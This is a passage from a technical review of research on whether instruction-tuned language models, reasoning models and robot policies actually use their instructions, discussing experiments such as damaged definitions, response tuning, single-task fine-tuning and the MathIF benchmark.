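| Task labels only | 46.8 | 53.2 | 73.4 | 39.2 |

Removing the label information hurt performance as much as removing the whole definition. Removing descriptions of the input improved the smaller model's performance but lowered the larger model's classification score by almost 6 points, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that these descriptions are unnecessary fits the smaller model better. Larger models seem to use more of the definition, since the whole definition added 9 points to the larger model's score and only 4 to the smaller model's.

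The short form of metadata did about as well as the full definition. This is evidence that much of the definition's prose was redundant, but not that the model could do without an instruction, since a form that names the task's category and lists the answers is itself a brief instruction.

Yin and colleagues then separated the names of the labels from their meanings. Some classification tasks in the test used label sets that had appeared in training, while others used new ones. The table shows how scores changed when the definitions lacked each kind of information.

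| Labels in the test task | List of labels removed | Meanings of labels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | +0.1 | −13.2 |
| New | −15.9 | −6.1 |

A model needs the list of labels when it has not learned which words it may use. When the labels are familiar, it can do without the list, but it still needs the definition to explain what they mean in this task. "Yes" might mean that one sentence follows from another in one task and that a comment is offensive in the next. Removing the text that explains which meaning applies lowered performance by 13 points. Of all the results from these damaged definitions, this one best fits the prediction that models learn to use the parts of an instruction they need.

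Removing the labels from classification definitions also lowered the larger model's score on writing tasks by more than 5 points, although those tasks have no labels. Yin and colleagues do not explain this drop, but it shows that retraining on damaged definitions can change a model in ways that the missing information does not account for.

Another experiment shortened definitions only at test time, using models trained on full definitions. A program repeatedly tried deleting phrases from a definition and kept any deletion that didn't lower the model's score on 100 examples. The 3-billion-parameter model's definitions shrank to 41% of their original length, and its score on a different set of examples rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The shortened definitions were often ungrammatical. They kept 80% of the passages explaining what labels mean but only about half of those describing the action to perform,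 and sometimes lost the main verb.

A person could not easily follow such fragments without the worked examples. But the improvement shows that the deleted phrases had affected the model, even if only by distracting it. When Yin and colleagues reorganized the definitions into separate fields for input, action and output, and trained new models on them, scores rose by about 3 points for the smaller models and 1.5 for the largest. Part of the difficulty was probably finding the relevant information in long definitions written by many different people.

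### Unfamiliar wordings

A model that understands an instruction should also understand a good paraphrase of it. *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, a paper submitted to the 2024 ICLR conference, tested this with 319 new instructions written by 36 graduate students in language processing. It compared these with instructions the models had seen in training for the same types of task.

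| Model | Familiar wording | New wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | −2.2 |
| T0++, 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | −2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | −5.2 |

These losses were modest on average, and T0++'s was not statistically significant. But some types of task had much larger losses, such as choosing among several categories, where Alpaca lost 14 to 16 points. Scores also varied more among new wordings than among familiar ones. In a separate comparison of Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between familiar and new wordings did not shrink with size.

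In another test, on seven datasets, the largest Flan-T5 did better with wrong instructions it had seen in training than with correct instructions it had not seen. For example, when the task was to identify the language of a sentence, the wrong instruction was to name the category that four words belong to. The researchers chose wrong instructions that required the same output format as the correct ones, so the model could still infer the task from the list of possible answers.

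We would expect roughly this from a model that treats instructions partly as codes, though a model using only codes would have done far worse with new wordings. The paper suggests that the model's internal representations are the cause. The model tended to lose less accuracy on new instructions whose representations were closer to those of familiar ones, but the relationship was weak.

Fine-tuning the whole model on examples with reworded instructions lowered its scores on both familiar and new wordings. The researchers got better results by keeping the model's weights fixed and training only a few extra vectors at the start of the prompt, with a penalty for differences between the model's predictions for two wordings of the same request. On new wordings of the BIG-Bench tasks, this raised Flan-T5's score by 1.8 points and Alpaca's by 3.7.

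A model that understands instructions should give the same answer when only the wording changes and a different answer when the request changes. Stability under rewording isn't enough to show understanding, because a model that ignored every instruction would also be perfectly stable. Webson and Pavlick criticized T0 for this reason, calling it somewhat too robust because it did well whether or not the prompt made sense.

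### Was the instruction needed?

A good objection to the more pessimistic reading of these experiments is that, in most of them, the model could work out the task without the instruction. Two sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no" suggest a judgement about how the sentences relate. A list of languages suggests that the task is to identify the language of a text, and two worked examples alone can define a task. This is the input shortcut, with labels and worked examples as further clues, so training gave the model little reason to use the instruction.

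On this view, the experiments show that the tasks didn't require the instructions, not that models can't learn to read them. The detailed results support this view. Simplifying definitions in the test lowered Alpaca's performance only a little on classification, where the labels remained, but much more on writing, where nothing replaced the deleted text. Models needed to be told what familiar labels meant because those labels had different meanings in different tasks.

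But the reply doesn't show that the models understood their instructions. It explains why a model might learn to ignore a question, which presupposes that the model did ignore it. If T0++ had read "Is that grammatically correct?" as a request, it would have judged the grammar instead. Its success on language inference is therefore evidence that it had the skill and recognized when to use it, but not that it was following the instruction.

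Except for GPT-3, the models in these tests had at most 13 billion parameters, and all of them date from 2023 or earlier. The results give reason to doubt what benchmark scores showed about instruction following at the time. They don't show how a current model would respond to a misleading instruction, because developers have since changed model sizes and training data.

If the reply is right, the remedy is to change the training data so that the model can't infer the task from the input. Researchers have tried this, as well as two changes that still let the model infer the task that way.

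### Many instructions for one input

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MUFFIN*, built a dataset that pairs each input with many instructions. They argue that the common method of pairing one instruction with many inputs makes models too sensitive to the input and too likely to miss explicit requirements, such as a five-word limit. Another common method uses requests that need no separate input, such as asking for the name of the highest mountain, and they argue that it prepares models poorly for tasks that do need one.

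To build the dataset, the researchers gave ChatGPT a text, asked it to list as many aspects of the text as it could, and then had it write tasks based on each aspect. They also used GPT-4 to find existing human-written instructions that suited the text. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers discarded instructions too similar to others for the same input. The dataset has 1,463 inputs and about 68,000 examples, an average of 46 instructions per input.

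By the earlier calculation, if 46 instructions were equally common and all required different answers, reading the instruction would be worth log₂ 46, or about 5.5 bits per example. The true figure is probably lower, because different requests can have overlapping answers. Still, no rule that uses only the input could fit more than a small share of these data.

Lou and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and tested them on four zero-shot benchmarks. The models did better on three of the four than models trained on earlier datasets of the two usual kinds, most of which were also written with language models. This fits the prediction, even though Lou and colleagues' training data contained many errors. When two graduate students checked 200 of its examples, only 72.5% had a valid instruction, a suitable input and a correct answer.

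The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing inputs, because the datasets also differ in their texts, types of task and length of answers. A cleaner experiment would use the same instructions, number of examples and source of answers, and vary only whether different instructions share inputs. The benchmarks also mostly pair each input with a single task, so they can show that the resulting models are better at new tasks, but not directly that the models' answers depend more on the instruction.

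The dataset's multiple-choice tasks may even weaken the effect, because a model might sometimes pick the best option without relying much on the instruction. These tasks make up about 40% of the instructions. Lou and colleagues added them because language models tend to write too few classification tasks. They took many open-ended tasks and asked ChatGPT for wrong answers to go with the right one. To stop the model from learning to favour a particular letter, they labelled the options with random letters, numbers or symbols.

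### Including the instruction in the loss

In ordinary instruction tuning, developers calculate the loss only on the response. The model receives the instruction as input, but it isn't trained to predict the instruction's words.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tested whether it should. They gave one weight, λₚ, to the loss on the prompt and another, λᵣ, to the loss on the response:

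loss = −(λₚ × log probability of the prompt + λᵣ × log probability of the response given the prompt) / N

N is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. The standard method sets λₚ to 0 and λᵣ to 1, while treating the whole sequence as ordinary text sets both to 1. The researchers tried 35 combinations of weights on each pairing of five models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and three training datasets. They tested the resulting 525 models on five benchmarks.

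The best combination of weights for each model and dataset beat the standard one by 6.55% on average. This overstates the gain a developer should expect, because the researchers picked the best of 35 results after seeing the benchmark scores. The standard method was one of the 35, so the gain could not have been negative. The researchers also stress that the standard weights were not the best for any of the 15 pairs of model and dataset. But if all 35 combinations were equally good, any particular one would come first less than once, on average, across 15 pairs.

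The evidence for including the prompt in the loss is weaker still. Chatterjee and colleagues looked at each benchmark separately, found that a non-zero prompt weight was best in 43 of 75 cases, and concluded that ignoring the prompt is a mistake. But 30 of the 35 combinations had a non-zero prompt weight, so picking the best one at random would have given a non-zero weight in about 64 cases. A prompt weight of zero was therefore best more often than expected by chance.

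The best prompt weight averaged 0.48 for IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether a response meets explicit requirements, and between 0.17 and 0.36 for the other benchmarks. This might mean that learning to predict instructions helps a model follow them. But a random choice among the combinations would average 0.51, so the IFEval result could also mean that the prompt weight makes little difference there.

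According to Chatterjee and colleagues, earlier work by Shi and colleagues found that giving prompts and responses equal weight helped when prompts were long and responses short, or when there were few training examples. In the new experiments, giving both full weight produced the best average for only one of the 15 pairs.

The derivation of when reading the instruction lowers the loss doesn't predict a large effect from training a model to predict instructions, because this training doesn't change how much information an instruction carries about the response. Any benefit would have to be indirect, for instance through better internal representations of requests. There is some evidence for this, since training on prompts alone, with no loss on responses, improved IFEval scores over the untuned model in many cases. This is the reverse of response tuning, which trains on responses without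 the instructions.

Models trained with a lower weight on responses changed their behaviour less when the prompt contained a spelling error or a harmless rewording. It is unclear whether these models understood the rewordings better or had become less responsive to the prompt, since a lower weight trains a model less strongly to produce the right response.

### Training on noisy instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, damaged instructions in training to see whether models would cope better with careless users. They used about 123,000 examples and six kinds of damage: removing common function words, shuffling, deleting, replacing or inserting words, and adding spelling mistakes. Each kind except function-word removal affected about a quarter of the words in an instruction. They trained two sizes each of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 with none, some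 or all of the instructions damaged. Both model families are newer than the models in the earlier tests of damaged or reworded instructions.

The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama on two benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The prompts for both benchmarks included worked examples.

| Instructions in fine-tuning | MMLU, sound prompts | MMLU, damaged prompts | BBH, sound prompts | BBH, damaged prompts |
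|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.8 | 68.5 | 78.3 | 68.1 |
| All sound | 78.1 | 71.4 | 81.8 | 70.1 |
| All damaged | 78.6 | 72.8 | 81.7 | 70.8 |

Training on damaged instructions did no harm and helped slightly with damaged prompts. The other models showed similarly small and mixed effects. In a separate experiment, a smaller Llama scored 62.3 on BBH when trained on instructions with all their words in random order and 60.9 when trained on the original instructions. That difference is too small to establish that shuffling helps, but it rules out a large loss.

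Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the models may infer the task largely from the input, as in the reply above. The damage may also have left most of the useful information in place. "French the into sentence translate" still identifies the task, and with many examples a model can learn what such a jumble requires. If a network with only word counts can learn a good deal from an instruction, a large pretrained model should be able to as well. Under either explanation, damaged instructions would do little harm in training, so the result can't show whether the models learned to read them.

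Damaging the test instructions had a much larger effect. It lowered the scores of the fine-tuned models in the table by about 6 or 7 points on MMLU and 11 or 12 on BBH, whether their training instructions had been sound or damaged. The untuned model's scores fell by similar amounts, so much of this sensitivity to the prompt existed before instruction tuning.

In some BBH questions, the instruction contains the whole task and the input contains only the possible answers. One asks which of two phrases has its adjectives in the correct order. The Llama model trained on damaged instructions answered correctly when the question lacked its function words or contained spelling mistakes. It failed when "following" replaced "correct", or when "sentence" and "order" were missing. These are only four examples, but the model failed where the damage had removed what the question asked, and a careful human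 reader would have struggled there too.

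## Models trained on one task or one domain

If every training example asks for the same thing, reading the instruction doesn't lower the loss. A model trained this way can still follow instructions if pretraining taught it how requests and responses go together and fine-tuning leaves that knowledge usable. In experiments, some models tuned on a single task answer all kinds of requests, while others give the same type of answer to almost every prompt.

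### Training on responses alone

Response tuning means fine-tuning a model on good responses without the requests, so the model can't learn from this training which response belongs to which request. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this on two pretrained 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and OLMo. They used the responses from LIMA, a set of 1,030 varied requests with carefully chosen answers.

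They scored the results with AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which of two responses to a request is better, with a correction for length. They compared each model with the same pretrained model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Response-tuned Llama-2 won 43.3% of its comparisons, while untuned Llama-2 won 2.4%. Response-tuned OLMo won 43.7%, and untuned OLMo won 4.7%.

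A win rate compares the quality of responses and doesn't measure the share of requests a model carried out. The opponents were also modest, tuned on about a thousand examples. Even so, response tuning closed most of the gap with these opponents without showing the models any requests.

Hewitt and colleagues also checked some less interesting explanations. The prompts marked the user's and assistant's turns, and the word "assistant" might have been a hint. When the researchers replaced the two names with "A" and "B", response-tuned Llama-2 still had a win rate of 41.8%. Some LIMA responses also begin by restating the request, which could teach the model how requests and responses are connected. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the 99 they found, and OLMo's win rate stayed at about 43%. They included OLMo because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining,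 but nobody outside Meta could be sure of that for Llama-2.

At about the same time, An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran similar experiments, training four newer models on responses from three datasets. Human raters found 90% of answers from the response-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 acceptable, and 84% of those from the 2-billion-parameter version.

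An and colleagues also used InFoBench, which breaks each of 500 requests into separate requirements and measures the share that a response meets. This comes closer to testing whether a model uses the instruction, because a response on the right topic can still miss a requirement.

| Model | Untuned | Response tuning | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B | 21% | 60% | 68% |
| Mistral, 7B | 34% | 71% | 75% |
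| Llama-3.1, 8B | 36% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma-2, 9B | 28% | 74% | 79% |

Response tuning produced 80% to 90% of the improvement that instruction tuning did. The remaining difference seems to be in how closely the models follow the details of a request. For example, when asked for exam questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons, the instruction-tuned Llama did exactly that, while the response-tuned one put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

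### Refusing the right requests

A model could do fairly well on general requests by writing helpful-sounding text about whatever the prompt mentions. Refusals are a stricter test because the model has to decide which requests to refuse. An and colleagues added 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary responses, again leaving out the requests. They then tested the models on unsafe requests and on harmless ones with similar words.

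Adding refusals to the training data of the response-tuned Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters raised its refusal rate from 24% to 72% on unsafe requests and from 14% to 20% on harmless ones. Because the increases were so unequal, the model must have used knowledge from pretraining to match refusals to unsafe requests, rather than merely learning to refuse more often. The same model trained on requests paired with responses refused 80% of unsafe requests and 16% of harmless ones.

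Other models refused far fewer unsafe requests when trained without the pairs. With the same data, the smaller Gemma refused 25% after response tuning and 69% after instruction tuning, while Mistral refused 41% and 69%, respectively. An and colleagues conclude that pretrained models can already identify unsafe requests, but how far a developer can rely on this varies by model.

### What the untuned model already prefers

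Pretrained models respond badly to requests before tuning, even though they may already be able to match responses to requests. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that an untuned model gives the right response a higher probability than good responses to other requests, but gives an even higher probability to text that isn't a response at all, such as a second request.

One test paired requests at random and measured how often a model, given one request, assigned a higher probability to that request's own response than to the other's. Guessing would favor the right response half the time. Llama-2 favored it in 80.4% of cases without instruction tuning and 77.4% with it. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Instruction tuning therefore didn't improve the models' ranking of responses.

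However, this is an easy test. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, a model could rank the recipe above an essay on tax law just by matching topics. A harder test would compare two responses on the same topic, such as a recipe for tiramisu and a history of it. The results support the idea that models learn much of the connection in pretraining, but they don't show that untuned models distinguish between tasks as well as tuned ones do.

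### Training on poems, recipes or chess

Response tuning still shows the model a wide variety of good answers. To test whether that variety was necessary, Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned the two models on narrow tasks, this time with both prompts and responses. The table gives their win rates against the models instruction-tuned on LIMA.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
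| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Chess games, given the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Python code, given a short request | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes, given the name of a dish | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Poems, given a title | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Solutions to school mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |

Every task except chess greatly improved responses to general requests, although none came close to response tuning. The models mostly didn't perform their training task when given other requests. When Hewitt and colleagues asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on recipes began with a hyphen, as its ingredient lists did, and then listed states with the origins of their names. The model trained on chess, however, printed a chess game.

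The model trained on school mathematics closely followed the style of its training data when a request resembled a school problem. On most other requests, it gave an ordinary answer and then added four hash signs and a number, the way solutions in its training data end. Its style therefore varied with the request, although its training had never required this.

Hewitt and colleagues suspect that training on chess games failed because most games start with one of a few moves, so the model learned to begin every response with one. Another possible reason is that the prompt gives the players' ratings, which reveal almost nothing about the moves, so the model can predict a game almost as well without reading the prompt. It couldn't write the right poem without reading the title. An uninformative prompt can't be the whole explanation, since response tuning worked with no requests in the prompt.

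The instruction also varied within some of the training tasks. Each request for Python code describes a different program, so a model trained on these requests has to read fairly detailed instructions within one domain. Yet OLMo improved less on general requests after this training than after training on recipes, poems or mathematics, so practice at reading detailed requests evidently didn't determine the ranking.

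### Three rules without any training

If such different kinds of training all make a model respond to requests, the necessary change may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by writing a program that adjusts the untuned Llama-2's probabilities while it generates text. At each step, the program gives every token a score, and the new probability is

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

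Here w is the next token, x is the text so far, p_rules is proportional to e raised to the token's score, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A score of 1 therefore multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7 relative to a token with a score of 0. Three rules determine the scores:

- The token that ends the response has a score that rises steadily from 0 to 15 over the first 250 tokens.
- Fifteen tokens have a fixed score. The score is negative for words such as "I" and "should", which the untuned model often used in mistaken refusals, and slightly positive for line breaks and list marks.
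- Every token that has already appeared in the response has a score of −1.5, which cuts its odds to about a fifth.

With all three rules, Llama-2 won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, about the same as after the best single-task training. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule for ending the response, to 14.3% without the penalty on repetition, and to 16.3% without the fixed scores.

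None of the rules depends on the content of the request, so whatever made the responses suitable must have come from the pretrained model. The rules stopped it from rambling, repeating itself and copying the prompt's formatting. This fits the earlier result in which a few worked examples brought FLAN's untuned model up to FLAN's level on several tasks.

The result has limits. The researchers adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of requests, and they say only one of the three sample responses they print is really a good answer. In his blog post on the paper, Hewitt says single-task training probably doesn't teach models these particular rules. The rules show that a simple change can be enough, but they don't show which change fine-tuning makes.

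### Single-task experts against T0

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared single-task models directly with a multi-task one in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*. They trained a separate "expert" for each of 296 prompts across 36 datasets, nearly all from T0's training mixture. Each expert was a small set of weights added to a 3-billion-parameter T5 model whose own weights stayed fixed. They tested the experts on the 11 held-out datasets from the T0 study.

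Seven of the 296 experts had a higher average accuracy than the 3-billion-parameter T0. The best had trained only on Cosmos QA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions that require common sense, and scored 54.6%, compared with T0's 51.4%. Jang and colleagues say this casts doubt on the belief that training on more tasks makes a better model. That belief rests partly on the gains Wei and colleagues found when they added groups of tasks.

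Jang and colleagues chose the best of 296 experts by its results on the test datasets, which favours experts that did well by chance. They then tried the same expert on 13 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult and varied tasks. Its average was still 1.3 points above T0's, but it did worse than T0 on seven of the 13.

On the three of the 11 datasets that ask for the best continuation of a text, the expert beat T0 by an average of 14 points. Such tasks hardly need an instruction, as the results from FLAN and T0 suggested. On the other eight datasets, the expert was about 1 point behind. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the expert scored 49.5%, no better than guessing, while T0 scored 60.6%.

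The expert's training prompt was called "no_prompt_text", which suggests that it contained no written instruction. The expert's high average is therefore poor evidence that single-task training teaches a model to follow instructions. It is better evidence that a model can get a high average on T0's test datasets through other abilities.

No single expert did well on every task. The best expert on eight writing tasks, which was trained on dialogue summaries, scored 6.8 points higher than T0 on those tasks but 9.2 points lower on the original 11 datasets. Jang and colleagues therefore built a program to choose an expert for each new task. It compares 32 examples of the task, without their answers, to stored training examples and picks the expert whose examples match most often. The chosen experts scored 2 points higher than T0 on the 11 datasets but 5.4 points lower on the writing tasks. Because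 the program selects experts by text similarity, it can succeed without any model understanding the instruction.

The same study found a weakness in multi-task training. mT0, a multilingual relative of T0, was trained to summarize English text and to translate, but not to do both at once. When asked to summarize a text and translate the summary into Korean, it did very poorly, and in one example it wrote the summary in English. Combining the weights of a summarization expert and a translation expert gave an average overlap score of 12.4 over five languages, compared with 9.7 for mT0. However, the researchers chose which experts to combine, so they interpreted the instruction themselves.

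### One answer format for everything

The clearest case of single-task training destroying a model's ability to do other tasks comes from Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, where the answer is always "True" or "False". During training, they tested it on other tasks, with one worked example in each prompt.

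After 300 steps of training, the model answered "True" or "False" to 90% of trivia questions. After 500 steps, it answered more than 99% of requests to translate English into German the same way. Wang and colleagues call this format specialization, where "format" means whatever the training outputs have in common, including their language, length and style.

To find out when the model learns the format, researchers shuffled the answers in a copy of the training data. A model trained on the shuffled copy can learn to answer "True" or "False", but not when each answer is correct. At the start of training, the real and shuffled data pushed the model's weights in almost the same direction. After 400 steps, the two directions had little in common. The model therefore learned the format first and the task afterwards.

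They then developed a method that keeps the format out of the model's weights. The first stage trains only a "soft prompt", a sequence of numbers placed before the input. The second stage keeps the soft prompt fixed and trains the model. For tasks with a different format, the user removes the soft prompt. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of RTE and English-to-French translation.

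| Test, with one worked example | Untuned | RTE | RTE, in two stages | RTE and French translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference (CB) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 | 80.4 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 | 15.8 |
| English to German translation | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.4 |

Two-stage training preserved the model's performance on trivia and reached slightly higher accuracy on RTE itself than ordinary training (92.8% versus 92.1%). The model could therefore learn to judge whether one sentence follows from another without damaging its other abilities, and most of the damage from ordinary training came from learning that every answer is "True" or "False".

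In the last column, training on RTE alone or on French translation alone reduced the trivia score almost to zero, but training on both left it close to the untuned model's score, although neither task involves trivia. By the earlier derivation, this mixture gives the model almost no training signal to use the instruction, since two sentences with a true-or-false question look nothing like a sentence to translate. But the model can no longer get a low loss by using one format for every prompt. The format has to depend on something in the prompt, which may be enough to preserve much of what the model could already do.

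This inference rests on one mixture, and the benefit was limited. German translation and summarization were still worse than before fine-tuning. A model trained only on French translation often wrote French when asked for German, and the model trained on the mixture may have kept some of that habit.

### Why the results differ

Hewitt and colleagues found that most single-task models answer general requests, while Wang and colleagues found a model that could do little besides its training task. Neither study varied the possible causes of this difference one at a time, so any explanation has to rely on comparing experiments that differ in several ways.

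The variety of the outputs is a plausible cause. RTE has two possible answers, and Wang and colleagues got an even worse result with a multiple-choice dataset whose answers are single letters. Chess games, the one failure in the study by Hewitt and colleagues, nearly all begin in one of a few ways. Poems and solutions to mathematics problems vary much more. French translations also vary, but training on them still did severe damage. Any feature that all the training outputs share seems to carry over, such as a choice of two words, the French language or four hash signs at the end. A shared feature does more harm if it determines the whole answer than if it only adds something to the end.

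The base model also matters. Wang and colleagues repeated the French training on PaLM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict the next word. Its trivia score fell only from 44.7 to 37.1, while mT5's fell from 17.6 to almost zero. PaLM was already much better at trivia, which may have made it less likely to lose that ability. The two models also differ in design, pretraining and fine-tuning settings, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

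PaLM's results also fit the idea that a model keeps doing its training task mainly on prompts similar to those it was trained on. Its score on English-to-German translation, which is similar to the training task, fell from 23.9 to 3.8. Hewitt and colleagues saw the same pattern in the model trained on school mathematics. But this idea can't explain why mT5 answered "True" or "False" to translation requests, which look nothing like RTE. A dissimilar prompt may keep a model from doing its training task only if the model already has a strong tendency to respond in some other way.

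The length of training explains less than one might expect. Hewitt and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples in batches of 64, with at most 20 passes through the data, so their runs lasted up to about 310 steps. Within the same number of steps, 90% of mT5's outputs were "True" or "False". But how much a step changes a model depends on the training settings, and Wang and colleagues found that the trade-off between the training task and other tasks became clearer when they trained for up to 20,000 steps.

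The researchers also used different criteria for when to stop training. Hewitt and colleagues chose the number of passes that gave the best responses to a separate set of general requests, while Wang and colleagues kept the version that did best on the training task. A developer who wants a good poetry model would probably use Wang and colleagues' criterion, and might see more format specialization than they would expect from the table of win rates.

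The scoring method may also explain why Jang and colleagues saw so little damage. On classification tasks, they took the most probable of the permitted answers as the model's answer, as the T0 study did. A model that would have written "True" in reply to every question could still have ranked the permitted answers sensibly. They also kept the base model's weights fixed when training their experts, but the format of responses could still have changed because the added weights affect every response.

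Single-task training doesn't reward a pretrained model for using instructions, but it doesn't always remove the ability to follow them. That makes it harder to attribute this ability to multi-task training. The right baseline for a multi-task model is the same pretrained model after response tuning or training on a narrow task, since an untuned model may fail simply because it doesn't stop after answering.

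### Reasoning models trained on mathematics

Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering. A common method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. Another is supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning written by a stronger model. Both methods can involve training in only one domain, although on a much larger scale than training on a thousand poems.

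*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark that tests whether such models still follow instructions. It has 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions, each with one to three added constraints. A constraint might tell the model to use no commas, answer in Chinese, write exactly three bullet points or end with a given phrase. A program checks every constraint, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. The researchers separately check whether the answer is correct.

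They tested 23 released models. The table shows six of them.

| Model | All constraints met | Correct, no constraints in prompt | Correct, constraints in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.6% | 71.4% | 57.6% |
| s1-32B | 21.0% | 62.9% | 61.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
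| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 9.1% | 46.9% | 37.1% |

The best model, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints only about half the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't measure how well the reasoning models of late 2026 follow constraints.

Across the 23 released models compared, those that solved more problems also tended to meet more constraints, with a correlation of about 0.77 between the two scores. This doesn't support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to follow instructions less well as their reasoning improves. Such a trade-off could still exist within each model's training, hidden by differences between models in size, data and general quality.

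The DeepSeek and s1 models in the table both have 32 billion parameters, and both were trained on reasoning with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. Yet one met all the constraints twice as often as the other. So a model can score low without reinforcement learning on reasoning, and the choice of training data probably matters a great deal.

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary instruction-tuned model built from the same base removes some of these differences. Fu and colleagues found that the reasoning versions scored lower on two general instruction-following benchmarks. But the two versions still had different training data, and different developers may have tuned them, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

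Controlled training runs are better evidence. Fu and colleagues report that both supervised training on long reasoning and reinforcement learning made models better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. Instruction following declined further as the reasoning became longer. Limiting the length of the reasoning improved instruction following but made the mathematics worse.

### Missing incentive or long outputs

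The derivation in terms of rewards suggests one cause. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer receives the same reward whether or not the model follows an instruction to avoid commas. If following the instruction makes the mathematics even slightly harder, the reward favours ignoring it. In MathIF, 21 of the 23 models solved fewer problems when the prompt contained constraints, so following constraints may well make the mathematics harder. Some of that drop could have other causes, such as the constraints distracting the model or changing how it writes its final answer.

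But the experiments with poems and response tuning show that a lack of reward doesn't by itself remove an ability, so something else must also contribute to the worse behaviour. Format specialization is a plausible cause, since models that write thousands of similar solutions may learn to write every solution that way. This remains a hypothesis, because MathIF measures only whether a model met the constraints, not why it failed.

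The evidence that long outputs contribute to these failures is more direct. Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning separates the instruction from the final answer, which makes the instruction harder to retain. Shortening the model's reasoning helped, which it shouldn't have if the model had lost the ability to interpret the constraints. This suggests that at least some failures come from not applying an instruction the model could have followed.

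Models also met the constraints more often on primary-school problems than on competition problems. Harder problems probably need longer reasoning, which fits this explanation, but they may also leave the model less able to attend to anything else. The limit of 16,384 tokens per response could also have contributed, because a response cut off at the limit couldn't end with a required phrase, even if the model was going to include it.

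These explanations imply different results from training in several domains. Adding programming and science problems might keep a model from applying the style of a mathematics solution to everything, just as adding French translation kept mT5 from answering every trivia question with "True" or "False". But it wouldn't by itself reward the model for obeying constraints, because the model can already tell the domain from the problem and the reward still depends only on the answer. A developer could create that incentive by giving the same problem with different constraints and rewarding the model only when it solves the problem and meets the constraints. If long reasoning is the main cause, even this training might leave many failures on the hardest problems.

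## Robot policies trained on language commands

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy turns camera images and a verbal command into robot movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned to connect images with text, and add a network called an action expert that outputs the movements. They then train the policy to imitate recorded demonstrations by predicting, at each moment, the next short stretch of movement from the current image, the command and the position of the arm.

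Robots allow a cleaner test of whether a model uses its instructions than most text tasks do. Because the input is a physical scene, researchers can list every task the training data contain for that scene. They can also change the command, leave the scene unchanged, and see which task the robot does.

### Scenes that reveal the task

*LIBERO* (2023) is a simulated benchmark with several suites of tasks for a robot arm. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share the same objects in the same positions, and only the goal differs. The command might be to put the bowl in the drawer or on the stove. In the Object suite, each of the ten tasks is to pick up and place a different object. In the Spatial suite, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but the bowl starts somewhere different in each task.

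Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, point out that each target in the Object suite has its own arrangement of other objects, so the layout reveals the target. In the Spatial suite, the bowl's starting position also reveals the target.

If the ten Goal tasks are equally common, the starting picture leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about the command. A policy without the command can succeed at most 10% of the time, by guessing the task. In the other two suites, such a policy could in principle always succeed. Even in the Goal suite, the command adds less information once the arm is moving, because a gripper halfway to the stove shows which task is under way.

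Lian and colleagues trained a policy on four LIBERO suites without showing it any commands. The fourth suite, Long, contains longer tasks.

| Suite | Success when trained with commands | Success when trained without commands |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
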